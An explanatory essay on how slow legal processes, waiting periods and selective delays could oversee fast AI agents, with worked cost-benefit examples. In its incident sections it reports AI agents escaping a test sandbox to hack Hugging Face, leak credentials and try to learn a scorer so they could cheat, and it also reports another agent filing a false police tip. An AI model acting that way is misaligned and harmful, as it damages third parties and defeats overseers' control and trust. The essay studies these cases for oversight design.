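# How deliberately slow legal and regulatory institutions can oversee fast AI agents

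## Why some legal processes are slow on purpose

Many legal processes include a deliberate delay, which is time that must pass before someone makes a decision or before the decision takes effect. A US agency that wants to issue a rule must usually publish a draft and let the public respond. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and then wait, typically for a month, before completing it. An understaffed office is also slow, but its delay is a backlog that nobody designed, and hiring would help.

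AI agents strain this arrangement because they act much faster than the institutions that oversee them. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled through a web browser to order groceries and book flights. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and extends it to drones, robots and any copies an agent makes of itself. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) defines agents more loosely, as systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An assistant that plans a whole trip but asks the user to approve each booking arguably fits Kolt's definition but not the stricter one.

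### The main delays and their lengths

Federal rulemaking in the United States includes two delays. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies act, requires an agency to let interested people submit written data, views or arguments on a proposed rule (text from the National Archives). The provision sets no length for this comment period, but it requires most substantive rules to be published in final form at least 30 days before they take effect. A federal appeals court held that publishing the proposal does not start those 30 days, so the two delays run one after the other (case on Justia). A 1947 manual on the Act, in the FSU Law Library, had already advised agencies to schedule time for both.

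Mergers are subject to a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass between notifying an authority of an action and taking it. The *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets out the timetable that the FTC and the Justice Department both use. After filing, the companies typically wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. If the investigating agency wants more documents, it issues a "second request". The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, or 10 days for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. The agencies can also end the wait early.

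Drug trials have a similar waiting period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company's application takes effect 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives it, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold" or gives the go-ahead sooner. As with mergers, the company may proceed if the government doesn't object before the waiting period ends.

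Appeals have no comparable fixed length, and the challenged decision often remains in force during an appeal unless it is suspended by a stay, which a court or agency can grant while it reviews the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) describes a case in which a district court struck down the FTC's new, longer merger form in February 2026. The FTC appealed and asked for a stay, but the appeals court denied the stay in March, and the old form came back into use while the appeal continued.

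Drug companies asked the FDA to let clinical holds, except those that protect patients, take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA declined in its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* because its reviewers had only 30 days to decide whether a study should begin. A hold that waited for an appeal would often have taken effect after the study had started.

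### What the time buys

The simplest benefit of a legal delay is that it gives officials time to gather information. Before 1976, companies often completed mergers before the government had studied them, and courts were reluctant to break up the merged firms. The Congressional Research Service recounts that supporters of a waiting period compared breaking up a merged firm to "trying to unscramble an omelet". The waiting period lets officials study a merger while the companies are still separate.

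The agencies look closely at very few deals. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025. After excluding those that could not legally draw a second request, the FTC counts initial investigations in about 9.7% and second requests in 2.1%, or 41 deals. The court that struck down the longer form relied on a similar figure. It reasoned that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, so every filer was paying for benefits in at most 8% of cases. That is a fair objection to the paperwork but a weaker one to the waiting period, since nobody knows beforehand which 41 deals will matter.

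Information is just as valuable when the actor is a machine, perhaps more so, since Kolt expects agents to take unintuitive actions that people will struggle to predict. But the merger waiting period works because the law also requires a filing, which two staffed agencies read. Pausing an agent for an hour without examining its plans would only delay the same action.

Delay also gives affected people a chance to object. *Direct Final Rulemaking* (Levin, 1995) recommends a procedure for uncontroversial rules in which the delay has only this purpose. An agency publishes a rule and declares that it will take effect unless someone objects within, say, 30 days. The FDA issued such a rule in September 2026 to update its terminology on animal testing, and published an ordinary proposal alongside it in case significant objections came in. Delaying an AI agent's action gives people this chance only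 if they hear about the action beforehand, and most of what an agent does appears in no official journal. The length of the delay should not depend on the agent's speed, because a tenant or a patient still needs days to learn of a decision, get advice and write back.

Some legal waiting periods give people time to reconsider choices made in anger or panic. AI agents don't have tempers that need to cool. Kolt argues that human agents often cause harm through bad motives, whereas AI agents often cause it through a lack of competence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine for a month, repeatedly selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. An overnight pause would not have corrected this unless someone had also checked the accounts and changed its instructions.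 The person directing an agent can still benefit from a wait. A frightened investor who tells an agent to sell everything may reconsider by evening, so a cooling-off rule should apply when the person gives the order, before the agent starts carrying it out.

Finally, delay gives courts, legislators and the press time to stop an official's bad decision before it takes effect. This matters most when the government's own enforcers use agents. Today, authorities detect and punish only some offences because their staff are limited. *Superintelligence and Law*, a 2026 article, raises the prospect of "perfect enforcement", in which fast agents find and penalise even trivial offences. It points out that this would give unprecedented legal power to the companies or governments that control the agents. A required pause before a penalty takes effect would then help limit that power, as understaffing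 now does by accident.

### Two gaps that people often confuse

Complaints that law is too slow for AI usually mix two problems. One is the pacing problem, the growing distance between fast technological change and slow legal adaptation. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are plain. Liu (2026) discusses both in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about robots and other AI with physical bodies, and splits the lag into three parts. Officials may not see what companies have deployed; they may see it but lack institutions that fit the problem; and help may come too late for the people who lose out. On Liu's account, the lag ends only when a measure takes effect, such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or money paid out, and not with a press statement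 or a preliminary consultation.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the pacing problem. It was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, five months before Operator appeared. Its duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, which poorly describes an agent that plans and adapts. Rules that describe the technology itself become outdated, but a rule about results can outlast many generations of models, just as a law against fraud needs no amendment each time fraudsters find a new tool. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on how organisations manage the identities of their AI systems, therefore goes too far in concluding that instruments which need drafting, consultation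 and legislation are structurally unable to keep up.

Agents can also act faster than officials can decide. The relevant response time runs from an agent's first harmful action until an institution's measure takes effect. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a proposal for automated policy enforcement, cites the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded an intrusion spreading from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. No procedure that requires a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act can finish in that time. The figure comes from a vendor and concerns network intrusions, so it is a poor guide to how fast an ordinary purchasing agent does damage. But such a procedure would still be too slow if the damage took several minutes.

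These problems need different solutions. A legislature could revise its AI statute every week and still have nobody on duty when an agent starts deleting records at 3 a.m. Software that blocks forbidden payments within a millisecond will keep using a two-year-old list until someone updates it.

### Why ordinary supervision may fail

People have long used rewards, monitoring and punishment to control those who act for them. Kolt doubts that any of these methods transfers easily to AI agents. A reward such as a share of the profits does not motivate a system that has no use for money.

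Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to judge even with a complete record. Asking people to supervise systems that companies build to outperform people is also somewhat circular. Other AI agents could do the monitoring. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitoring agents share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor and may encourage misplaced trust. Even good monitoring only finds problems and does not fix them. Many organisations do not yet monitor their agents well. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their agents while actively monitoring 47.1% of them.

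By default, an AI agent values neither money nor liberty, so fines and prison terms would not deter it. Engineers could try to give agents these interests, but Kolt expects this to backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Switching an agent off can also be costly if a business depends on it.

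Kolt acknowledges the objection that corporations cannot be imprisoned either, yet the law disciplines them through their assets and the people who run them. The law can discipline AI agents in a similar way, since the companies that make them care about their reputations and their money. Kolt is still right that penalties have to fall on those who design, operate and use agents, and those penalties come only as fast as courts work.

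### The argument over procedure

Even if some delay protects people, critics of American administrative law think the country has far too much of it. Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, lists offshore wind farms that lawsuits stalled for more than a decade and controlled burns that were held up by paperwork while wildfires burned. The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule took over five years and three hearings, and then a court threw it out because the agency had missed an early analysis. Mechanick blames statutes that Congress began adding on top of the Administrative Procedure Act in the 1960s. As part of the evidence, the paper compares road costs. New highway lanes, which trigger the extra procedures, have become much more expensive relative to their inputs, while repaving has not. This suggests that the procedures raise costs, but new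 lanes also need land, so procedure is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In medicine, a short mandatory wait can be a small part of a much longer delay. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a former FDA commissioner who put the average time from a company's first request for advice to the go-ahead for a trial at about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. The mandatory 30-day wait is less than a tenth of the American figure. According to the FDA official Mikhail, in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, companies routinely submit more data than they need to because they are unsure what the agency wants and fear a clinical hold. The FDA is now starting a pilot in which reviewers read parts of an application as they arrive, but its staff conceded, in the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*,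 that there is only so much time to save within the 30 days. Anyone who designs a waiting period for AI agents should expect that people will prepare for it, and that the preparation can take longer than the wait itself.

Critics also worry about capture, in which the regulated industry steers its regulator. The AI Act leaves much of its detail to standards and codes of practice, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. Long consultations also favour groups with enough money to take part until the end.

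Delay preserves whatever is already going on, so the merger analogy can mislead. While a merger waits 30 days, the companies stay separate, so the delay protects the public and consumers lose little. But the same delay to a rule on AI agents leaves the public exposed, because the agents keep running.

The counterargument, which Mechanick also makes, is that procedure restrains abuse of power. The older core of the Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge government action that is unlawful or arbitrary. When the Trump administration tried to stop a wind farm that was 80% complete, a court blocked the attempt within a month, and courts rejected five later attempts against other wind projects within six weeks. Mechanick finds overreach where the Supreme Court has closed off such challenges, notably for the president's own actions and for much discretionary spending. He selected these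 examples himself, but the checks he values most were quick. They depended on a right to demand reasons in front of a judge, and long studies and repeated hearings contributed almost nothing. Rules for overseeing AI agents could keep that right and drop much of the waiting, although even a month is a long time at the speed agents act.

### Slower agents, faster institutions, or liability

One response is to slow the agents down by making certain actions wait, as mergers do. This keeps human judgement in place but gives up some of the speed that made the agent worth using. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on designing AI and institutions together, warns that countries that keep to human decision cycles may forgo many of AI's advantages and struggle to compete. If agents' actions resemble mergers at all, the merger figures also suggest that a wait applied to every action will mostly delay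 harmless ones.

One way to oversee fast AI agents is to speed the institutions up, with shorter deadlines, specialised reviewers or software that makes the decision itself. In the extreme case, an AI regulator would guess what the public would approve and act on the guess. *Full-Stack Alignment* notes that representatives that extrapolate from people's past preferences lack accountability, and treats the legitimacy of institutions that move too fast for human oversight as an open question. Faster decisions also leave people less time to object.

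The remaining response is to let agents act and make someone pay for any damage afterwards. This doesn't require officials to act quickly, but a court must establish who answers for the agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. Compensation also works better for a botched grocery order than for the deletion of an archive that nobody had copied, because money cannot bring the archive back.

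## Measuring how far institutions lag behind an agent

An institution's response time is the time it takes to detect an agent's conduct, attribute it to a person or company, decide what to do about it, and put the decision into effect. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm becomes hard to undo.

Call the four parts D, A, C and E (detection, attribution, choice and effect), and let H be the time from the agent's first harmful action until the harm becomes hard to undo. The institution is in time only if

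D + A + C + E < H.

If detection alone takes longer than H, a regulator will act too late no matter how much it spends on faster hearings and orders.

The parts don't always come one after another. A company under attack can disconnect its own servers without knowing who the attacker is, so A doesn't apply to that company. A regulator must identify the developer before ordering it to stop its agent. H also depends on the kind of harm. A company can revoke a stolen password days later, although someone may have used it by then. But nobody can reliably recall a file that strangers have copied.

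### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later investigated at OpenAI's offices under terms that let the company redact non-public details. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on impossible tasks.

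Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date the attack ended comes from Hugging Face's timeline, and Schneier (2026) quotes the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
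| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action of the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by agents of unknown origin |
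| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last version of the research model that it found still running |

Hugging Face stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday the 13th. The attack was over by 14:14 that day, about 58 hours after the first leak of internal data. Most of that time fell on a weekend. Detection took more than 40 of those hours, and deciding how to respond and acting on it took at most about 16 in total.

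The agents needed much less time to do damage. They posted Hugging Face's credentials on their shared message board within 26 minutes of the first leak, and downloaded private source code 44 hours after the leak, early on 13 July. If Hugging Face had noticed a day sooner, it could probably have kept the source code private. Keeping the credentials off the board would have required somebody on duty on a Saturday to recognise the problem and act within 26 minutes. The damage was modest, since the agents reached no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to tests like ExploitGym.

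Attribution took longer than Hugging Face's detection had. It came about a week after detection and depended on two companies happening to share what they had found. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

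OpenAI responded much more slowly than Hugging Face. Its alert came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July. Staff then took five hours and 34 minutes to trace the activity and begin stopping the runs, so detection made up 98% of the response time. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

That percentage depends on the end point chosen. If the end point is 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the research model, detection's share falls to a little over half of the total. The earlier end point seems fairer, because by 20 July OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test and removed most of the agents' access to the internet. But anyone who quotes a response time should say which end point they used.

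### Could people have kept up?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. If a trained reviewer can assess one action a minute, five reviewers on each shift could have kept pace on average.

The calculation divides the number of actions in the whole campaign by the length of only part of it, the roughly two and a half days that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The 17,600 actions Hugging Face counted run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, which is about 108 hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also gives roughly four and a half days. The true average for the whole campaign is therefore about 163 actions an hour, or fewer than three a minute. For the shorter period, the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to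 12,699 actions over the last three days, or about 204 an hour. Either correction lowers the rate, which makes the reviewers' job look easier still.

The work arrived unevenly. The agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, so the average hourly rate rose from 47 to 320. The number of actions in the busiest ten minutes can't be determined from daily totals. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and that nearly all those active on the message board on 11 July joined in quickly. If 700 agents each take one action in the same minute, five reviewers who spend a minute on each action need two hours and 20 minutes to look at them all. On the afternoon of 11 July, the agents took less than two hours to go from their first command on a Hugging Face server to running commands on several servers and collecting cloud credentials from them.

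A bigger problem with the reviewer arithmetic is that Hugging Face identified those 17,600 actions afterwards, whereas reviewers working at the time would have had to find them. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of them never joined the attack. The recovered actions come to about 25 for each attacking agent. If 20,000 agents each took 25 actions over the same period, reviewers would face 500,000 actions, or 77 a minute, nearly all of them unrelated to Hugging Face. This rough illustration shows why a count of harmful actions understates the staff needed to catch them.

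Besides the recovered actions, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their board in a little over five days. The three outside investigators had six days on site. If they had split these items among themselves, read nothing else and worked eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They used AI agents to read the material, including one that, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, had participated in the hack. The investigators don't think this agent deceived them but cannot confirm it.

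Hugging Face also used AI models to analyse its logs, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, or roughly one per minute of the campaign. One person could almost keep up with that average rate. Human review at this pace is therefore realistic only if software selects and groups the actions first.

### Seconds, minutes and weeks

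The most alarming speed figures come from ordinary computer crime. Besides the 27-second intrusion, *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a "handoff" that took 22 seconds. Both figures are real, but neither describes a typical attack by an AI agent.

The 27-second figure comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and the first move onto another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest the company observed that year was 27 seconds. *Governing at Machine Speed* calls that intrusion AI-enabled, although CrowdStrike's announcement does not describe it that way.

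The 22-second figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which then carries out the extortion. The median time from the break-in to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Doing so doesn't require an AI agent, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

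In the same investigations, the median "dwell time", which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage it was 122 days. Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. This ratio is crude, because the two firms study different cases and one reports a median while the other reports an average. Still, only an enormous error would reverse the conclusion that the usual defender is days or weeks late. A person on duty might well act within 29 minutes if an alert arrived promptly. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

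Detection can also be slow when no sophisticated attacker is involved. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Anthropic set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

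Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, 83 days after the agent sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The agent's speed did not cause this delay, because it sent only one short message, which a person could have typed in a minute. A monitor that looks for bursts of activity would not have flagged it. Comparing the action with the agent's instructions might not have helped either, because Anthropic had forbidden the agent to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

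In this case the police avoided most of the harm without detecting an AI agent, because they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on to investigators. The people who receive an agent's output can sometimes stop the damage long before anyone knows where the output came from, but a more plausible tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

Victims do not always notice an intrusion before the developer does. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers a separate set of incidents, the earliest in April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations, two replied that they had not previously noticed the activity. Hugging Face, by contrast, had discovered its intruder before the developer did. An oversight regime that relies only on victims or only on developers to detect intrusions would therefore miss some cases.

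### Which part takes longest

On this evidence, detection and attribution look like the main sources of delay, at least for companies. If OpenAI had halved the five and a half hours it needed after the alert of 19 July, it would have saved less than three hours out of nearly twelve days. Halving the time to detection would have saved almost six days, although detection would still have come shortly after Hugging Face had ended the attack by itself.

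The earlier alerts complicate this. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an internal server as a message board. Although staff knew whose agents were responsible, the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, a second alert revealed a serious compromise of the same server. OpenAI took the server offline that day and made repairs, but restarted the evaluations two days later, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

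The decision to stop the runs for good came 22 days after an alert on 27 June. The decision made on 27 June itself was fast but, in hindsight, mistaken, and making it faster would have changed nothing. Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. noze recounts that several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them because the alerts were not rated severe enough.

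One could count such failures as slow detection by treating conduct as detected only when someone with the power to stop it understands that it is serious. By this definition, detection took until 19 July, because the leaders in charge of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered before then. The claim then holds, but the remedy is different, because more sensors would have added little when the existing ones had already gone off. OpenAI lacked a rule about which signs require a halt and who may order one, and it has since promised to write such rules.

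The claim is weakest for public bodies. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, so by then the attack had been both detected and attributed. On 3 August, Schneier, a security expert, was still asking why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. OpenAI's table of key events, which runs to 20 July, includes no step by any authority. Police or prosecutors may have been working without announcing it.

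A public response is easier to date in October. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported on 10 October, 81 days after OpenAI's disclosure, that the White House had directed AI firms to secure their systems. However, IANS presents the directive as a response to Anthropic's disclosures, which had come out the day before. If that is right, the government decided within about a day of learning about conduct that affected its own websites, and most of the delay before that was Anthropic's. Even so, by Liu's test a governance lag ends only when a measure takes effect, and a directive takes effect only when the firms change something.

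Formal procedure would further increase the share of the response time spent on the decision. Suppose an agency had learned of OpenAI's agents when OpenAI did, eleven and a half days after they reached the internet, and had then taken the 30 days that US merger law allows for a first review. The decision would have made up 72% of the response time.

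## Deciding which actions should wait

An institution that needs days to respond can still intervene in time if the agent has to wait before acting. But requiring a wait before every action would make most agents useless.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 200 actions a day. Of these 200,000 daily actions, 1% are hard to reverse, meaning that nobody can undo their effects or that undoing them would cost nearly as much as the harm itself. That 1% is close to what Anthropic has measured. The agents take 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions a day, and two of them are harmful.

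If every action had to wait an hour, and an agent couldn't start its next action until the last one had cleared, each agent would need more than eight days to finish one day's work. If a person also spent five minutes reviewing each action, the company would need about 2,080 reviewers working eight-hour days, or about two for every agent, and would probably gain little from using agents.

If no actions wait, the two harmful actions go through every day, and anyone who might have objected finds out afterwards. Making only the 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions wait would delay each agent by about two hours a day and occupy about 21 reviewers. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, favour this selective approach and want regulators to be able to require friction "at key points" in digital systems.

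### A test for when delay pays

Delaying an action pays when

q × a × H > c.

Here q is the share of actions that are harmful, a is the chance that the delay averts the harm, H is the harm from one such action (now an amount of money, not a time), and c is the cost of delaying one action. Delaying N actions costs a company N × c. About q × N of them are harmful, and the delay averts the harm from a fraction a of those, saving H each time. The total saving is about N × q × a × H, and N cancels out when we compare this with the cost.

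In the example fleet, two of the 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions are harmful, so q = 0.001. With a = 0.4 and H = $50,000, delay is worth up to $20 an action. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each action adds $5 to c. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as lateness costs the company less than $15 an action. Excluding the cost of lateness, the company spends $10,000 a day on review and avoids $40,000 of harm.

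If the company delayed all 200,000 actions to catch the same two, q would fall to 0.00001 and delay would be worth 20 cents an action. Review would cost $1 million a day and still avoid at most $40,000 of harm.

The term a, the chance that a delay averts harm, is the easiest to overlook. A delay usually averts harm only if someone looks at the action, recognises the problem and has the power to cancel. If reviewers look at 80% of the waiting actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they see, a is 0.4. If nobody reviews the action during the delay and no new information arrives, a is zero.

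Overloading reviewers also lowers a. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, 2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. It recommends that companies limit each reviewer's workload and test reviewers by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many they catch. A company can use that count to estimate a roughly, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

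Few companies will know q precisely, but they can estimate the smallest harm that justifies a wait, which is c / (q × a). With c = $5 and the fleet's other figures, that harm is $12,500, or $125,000 if harmful actions are ten times rarer. Even a company unsure of q by a factor of ten can therefore let actions that risk $500 in harm proceed and delay those that risk $1 million.

### Sorting actions

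Reversibility matters to the test because H should include only the harm that remains after someone has tried to undo the action. Suppose an agent overpays a cooperative supplier by $50,000 and staff can recover the money with $200 of work. H is then $200, and delay is worth 8 cents if the fleet's other figures stay the same. But an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. A payment that a bank can recall for one day is effectively permanent if the company checks its accounts monthly.

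The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Action | q | a | H after any undoing | Delay is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | 0.01 | 0.4 | $20 | $0.08 |
| Send a routine email to a customer | 0.002 | 0.5 | $500 | $0.50 |
| Pay a new supplier, where fraud is hard to spot | 0.001 | 0.05 | $50,000 | $2.50 |
| Delete records that have no backup | 0.001 | 0.4 | $50,000 | $20 |
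| Publish files that may contain private data | 0.001 | 0.6 | $200,000 | $120 |

Nobody can reliably recall an email, but the likely harm is too small to justify delaying it for a review that costs $5. The payment to a new supplier could do a lot of harm, but reviewers would rarely detect the problem by reading the invoice. A longer wait would help little, but a phone call to the supplier might raise the chance of detection, *a*, to 0.5, making the delay worth $25.

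A company may not count harm to third parties when it decides whether an action should wait. Suppose it bears only $10,000 of the $50,000 harm from deleted records and its customers bear the rest. The delay is then worth $4 to the company, so it won't pay $5 for a reviewer, even though the delay is worth $20 to the company and its customers together. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about regulation in general, that what seems best for a firm can harm others. This uncounted harm is the main economic case for mandated friction, where a rule imposes a delay on a whole class of actions. When the company bears all the harm itself, it already has a reason to choose sensibly.

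The test also assigns numerical values to things that people may not want to quantify. A legislature can, for example, give tenants time to answer an eviction notice regardless of the result.

Some actions shouldn't wait, even though mistakes would be serious, because delay would also do serious harm. Reid and colleagues mention a trial by the telecommunications company Telstra, in which agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications to working hardware. Making those agents wait an hour could mean another hour without service.

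### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible steps deserve extra caution. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Because development can't be undone, waiting has what economists call an option value (Arrow and Fisher wrote "quasi-option value"). It keeps the choice open until better information arrives. This value exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

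Suppose an agent is about to delete old customer records, which would save $1,000 in storage. There is a 1% chance that the company will need the records for a court case, and losing them would then cost $50,000. Deleting them now has an expected value of $1,000 − $500 = $500. An agent that compares this with keeping the records forever will delete them.

The agent could instead wait a week, at a cost of $20, while the legal department checks whether it needs the records. In 99 cases out of 100 it doesn't, and the agent deletes them. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 − $20 = $970, which is $470 better than deleting at once. If the lawyers never check, the agent deletes the records a week later with the same risk, and the company has lost $20. Option value therefore justifies waiting only if someone uses the time to get a particular piece of information.

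### How many actions are hard to reverse

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic and had Claude classify them. Each tool call is a single step in which a model runs code, contacts another program or sends a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible to Claude, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example fleet would take 1,600 irreversible actions a day instead of 2,000.

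The rate of irreversible calls is probably higher outside software engineering, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, so if none of those were irreversible, the rate among the rest would be about 1.6%. Sampling by call also gives more weight to a long coding job with many file edits than to a short job that ends in one large payment.

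Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, because it can't reliably link its customers' calls into sessions. This matters when steps that look harmless individually cause harm together. For example, an agent might delete a backup on Monday and the original on Tuesday. Someone who sees only Tuesday's deletion may assume the backup still exists.

In the same sample, about 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Estimated involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

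Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action. In its coding product, Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in light rules, but a fleet of agents also takes too many actions for people to approve each one. Interrupting an agent works well when a coding job is going in the wrong direction, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent, so there is still a case for making the most harmful irreversible actions wait.

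### Why undoing the damage may not work

A company could let an agent act without waiting and reverse any mistakes afterward. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will work reliably. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and there may be none after an agent has taken irreversible actions. An emergency switch triggered by certain events requires someone to specify them in advance, which is hard when agents face new situations. Both measures also come too late if the agent has already completed the critical step.

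The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to reverse a system's output and stop the system "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that this is technically feasible for agents. They add that the Act doesn't clearly require businesses that use these systems to implement the provider's oversight measures.

Rolling back an agent doesn't always undo what it did. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that a company can return its agents to an earlier state, but a customer who received a confidential file would still have it. Watching an agent doesn't always prevent harm either. They cite a director of alignment at Meta who watched her own agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, delete her emails.

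Sometimes the easiest solution is to make the action reversible. If deleted emails go to a folder that the agent can't empty, the agent can keep working and the owner has time to notice a mistake. Only permanent deletion has to wait. This doesn't work for publishing a secret, which can't be undone.

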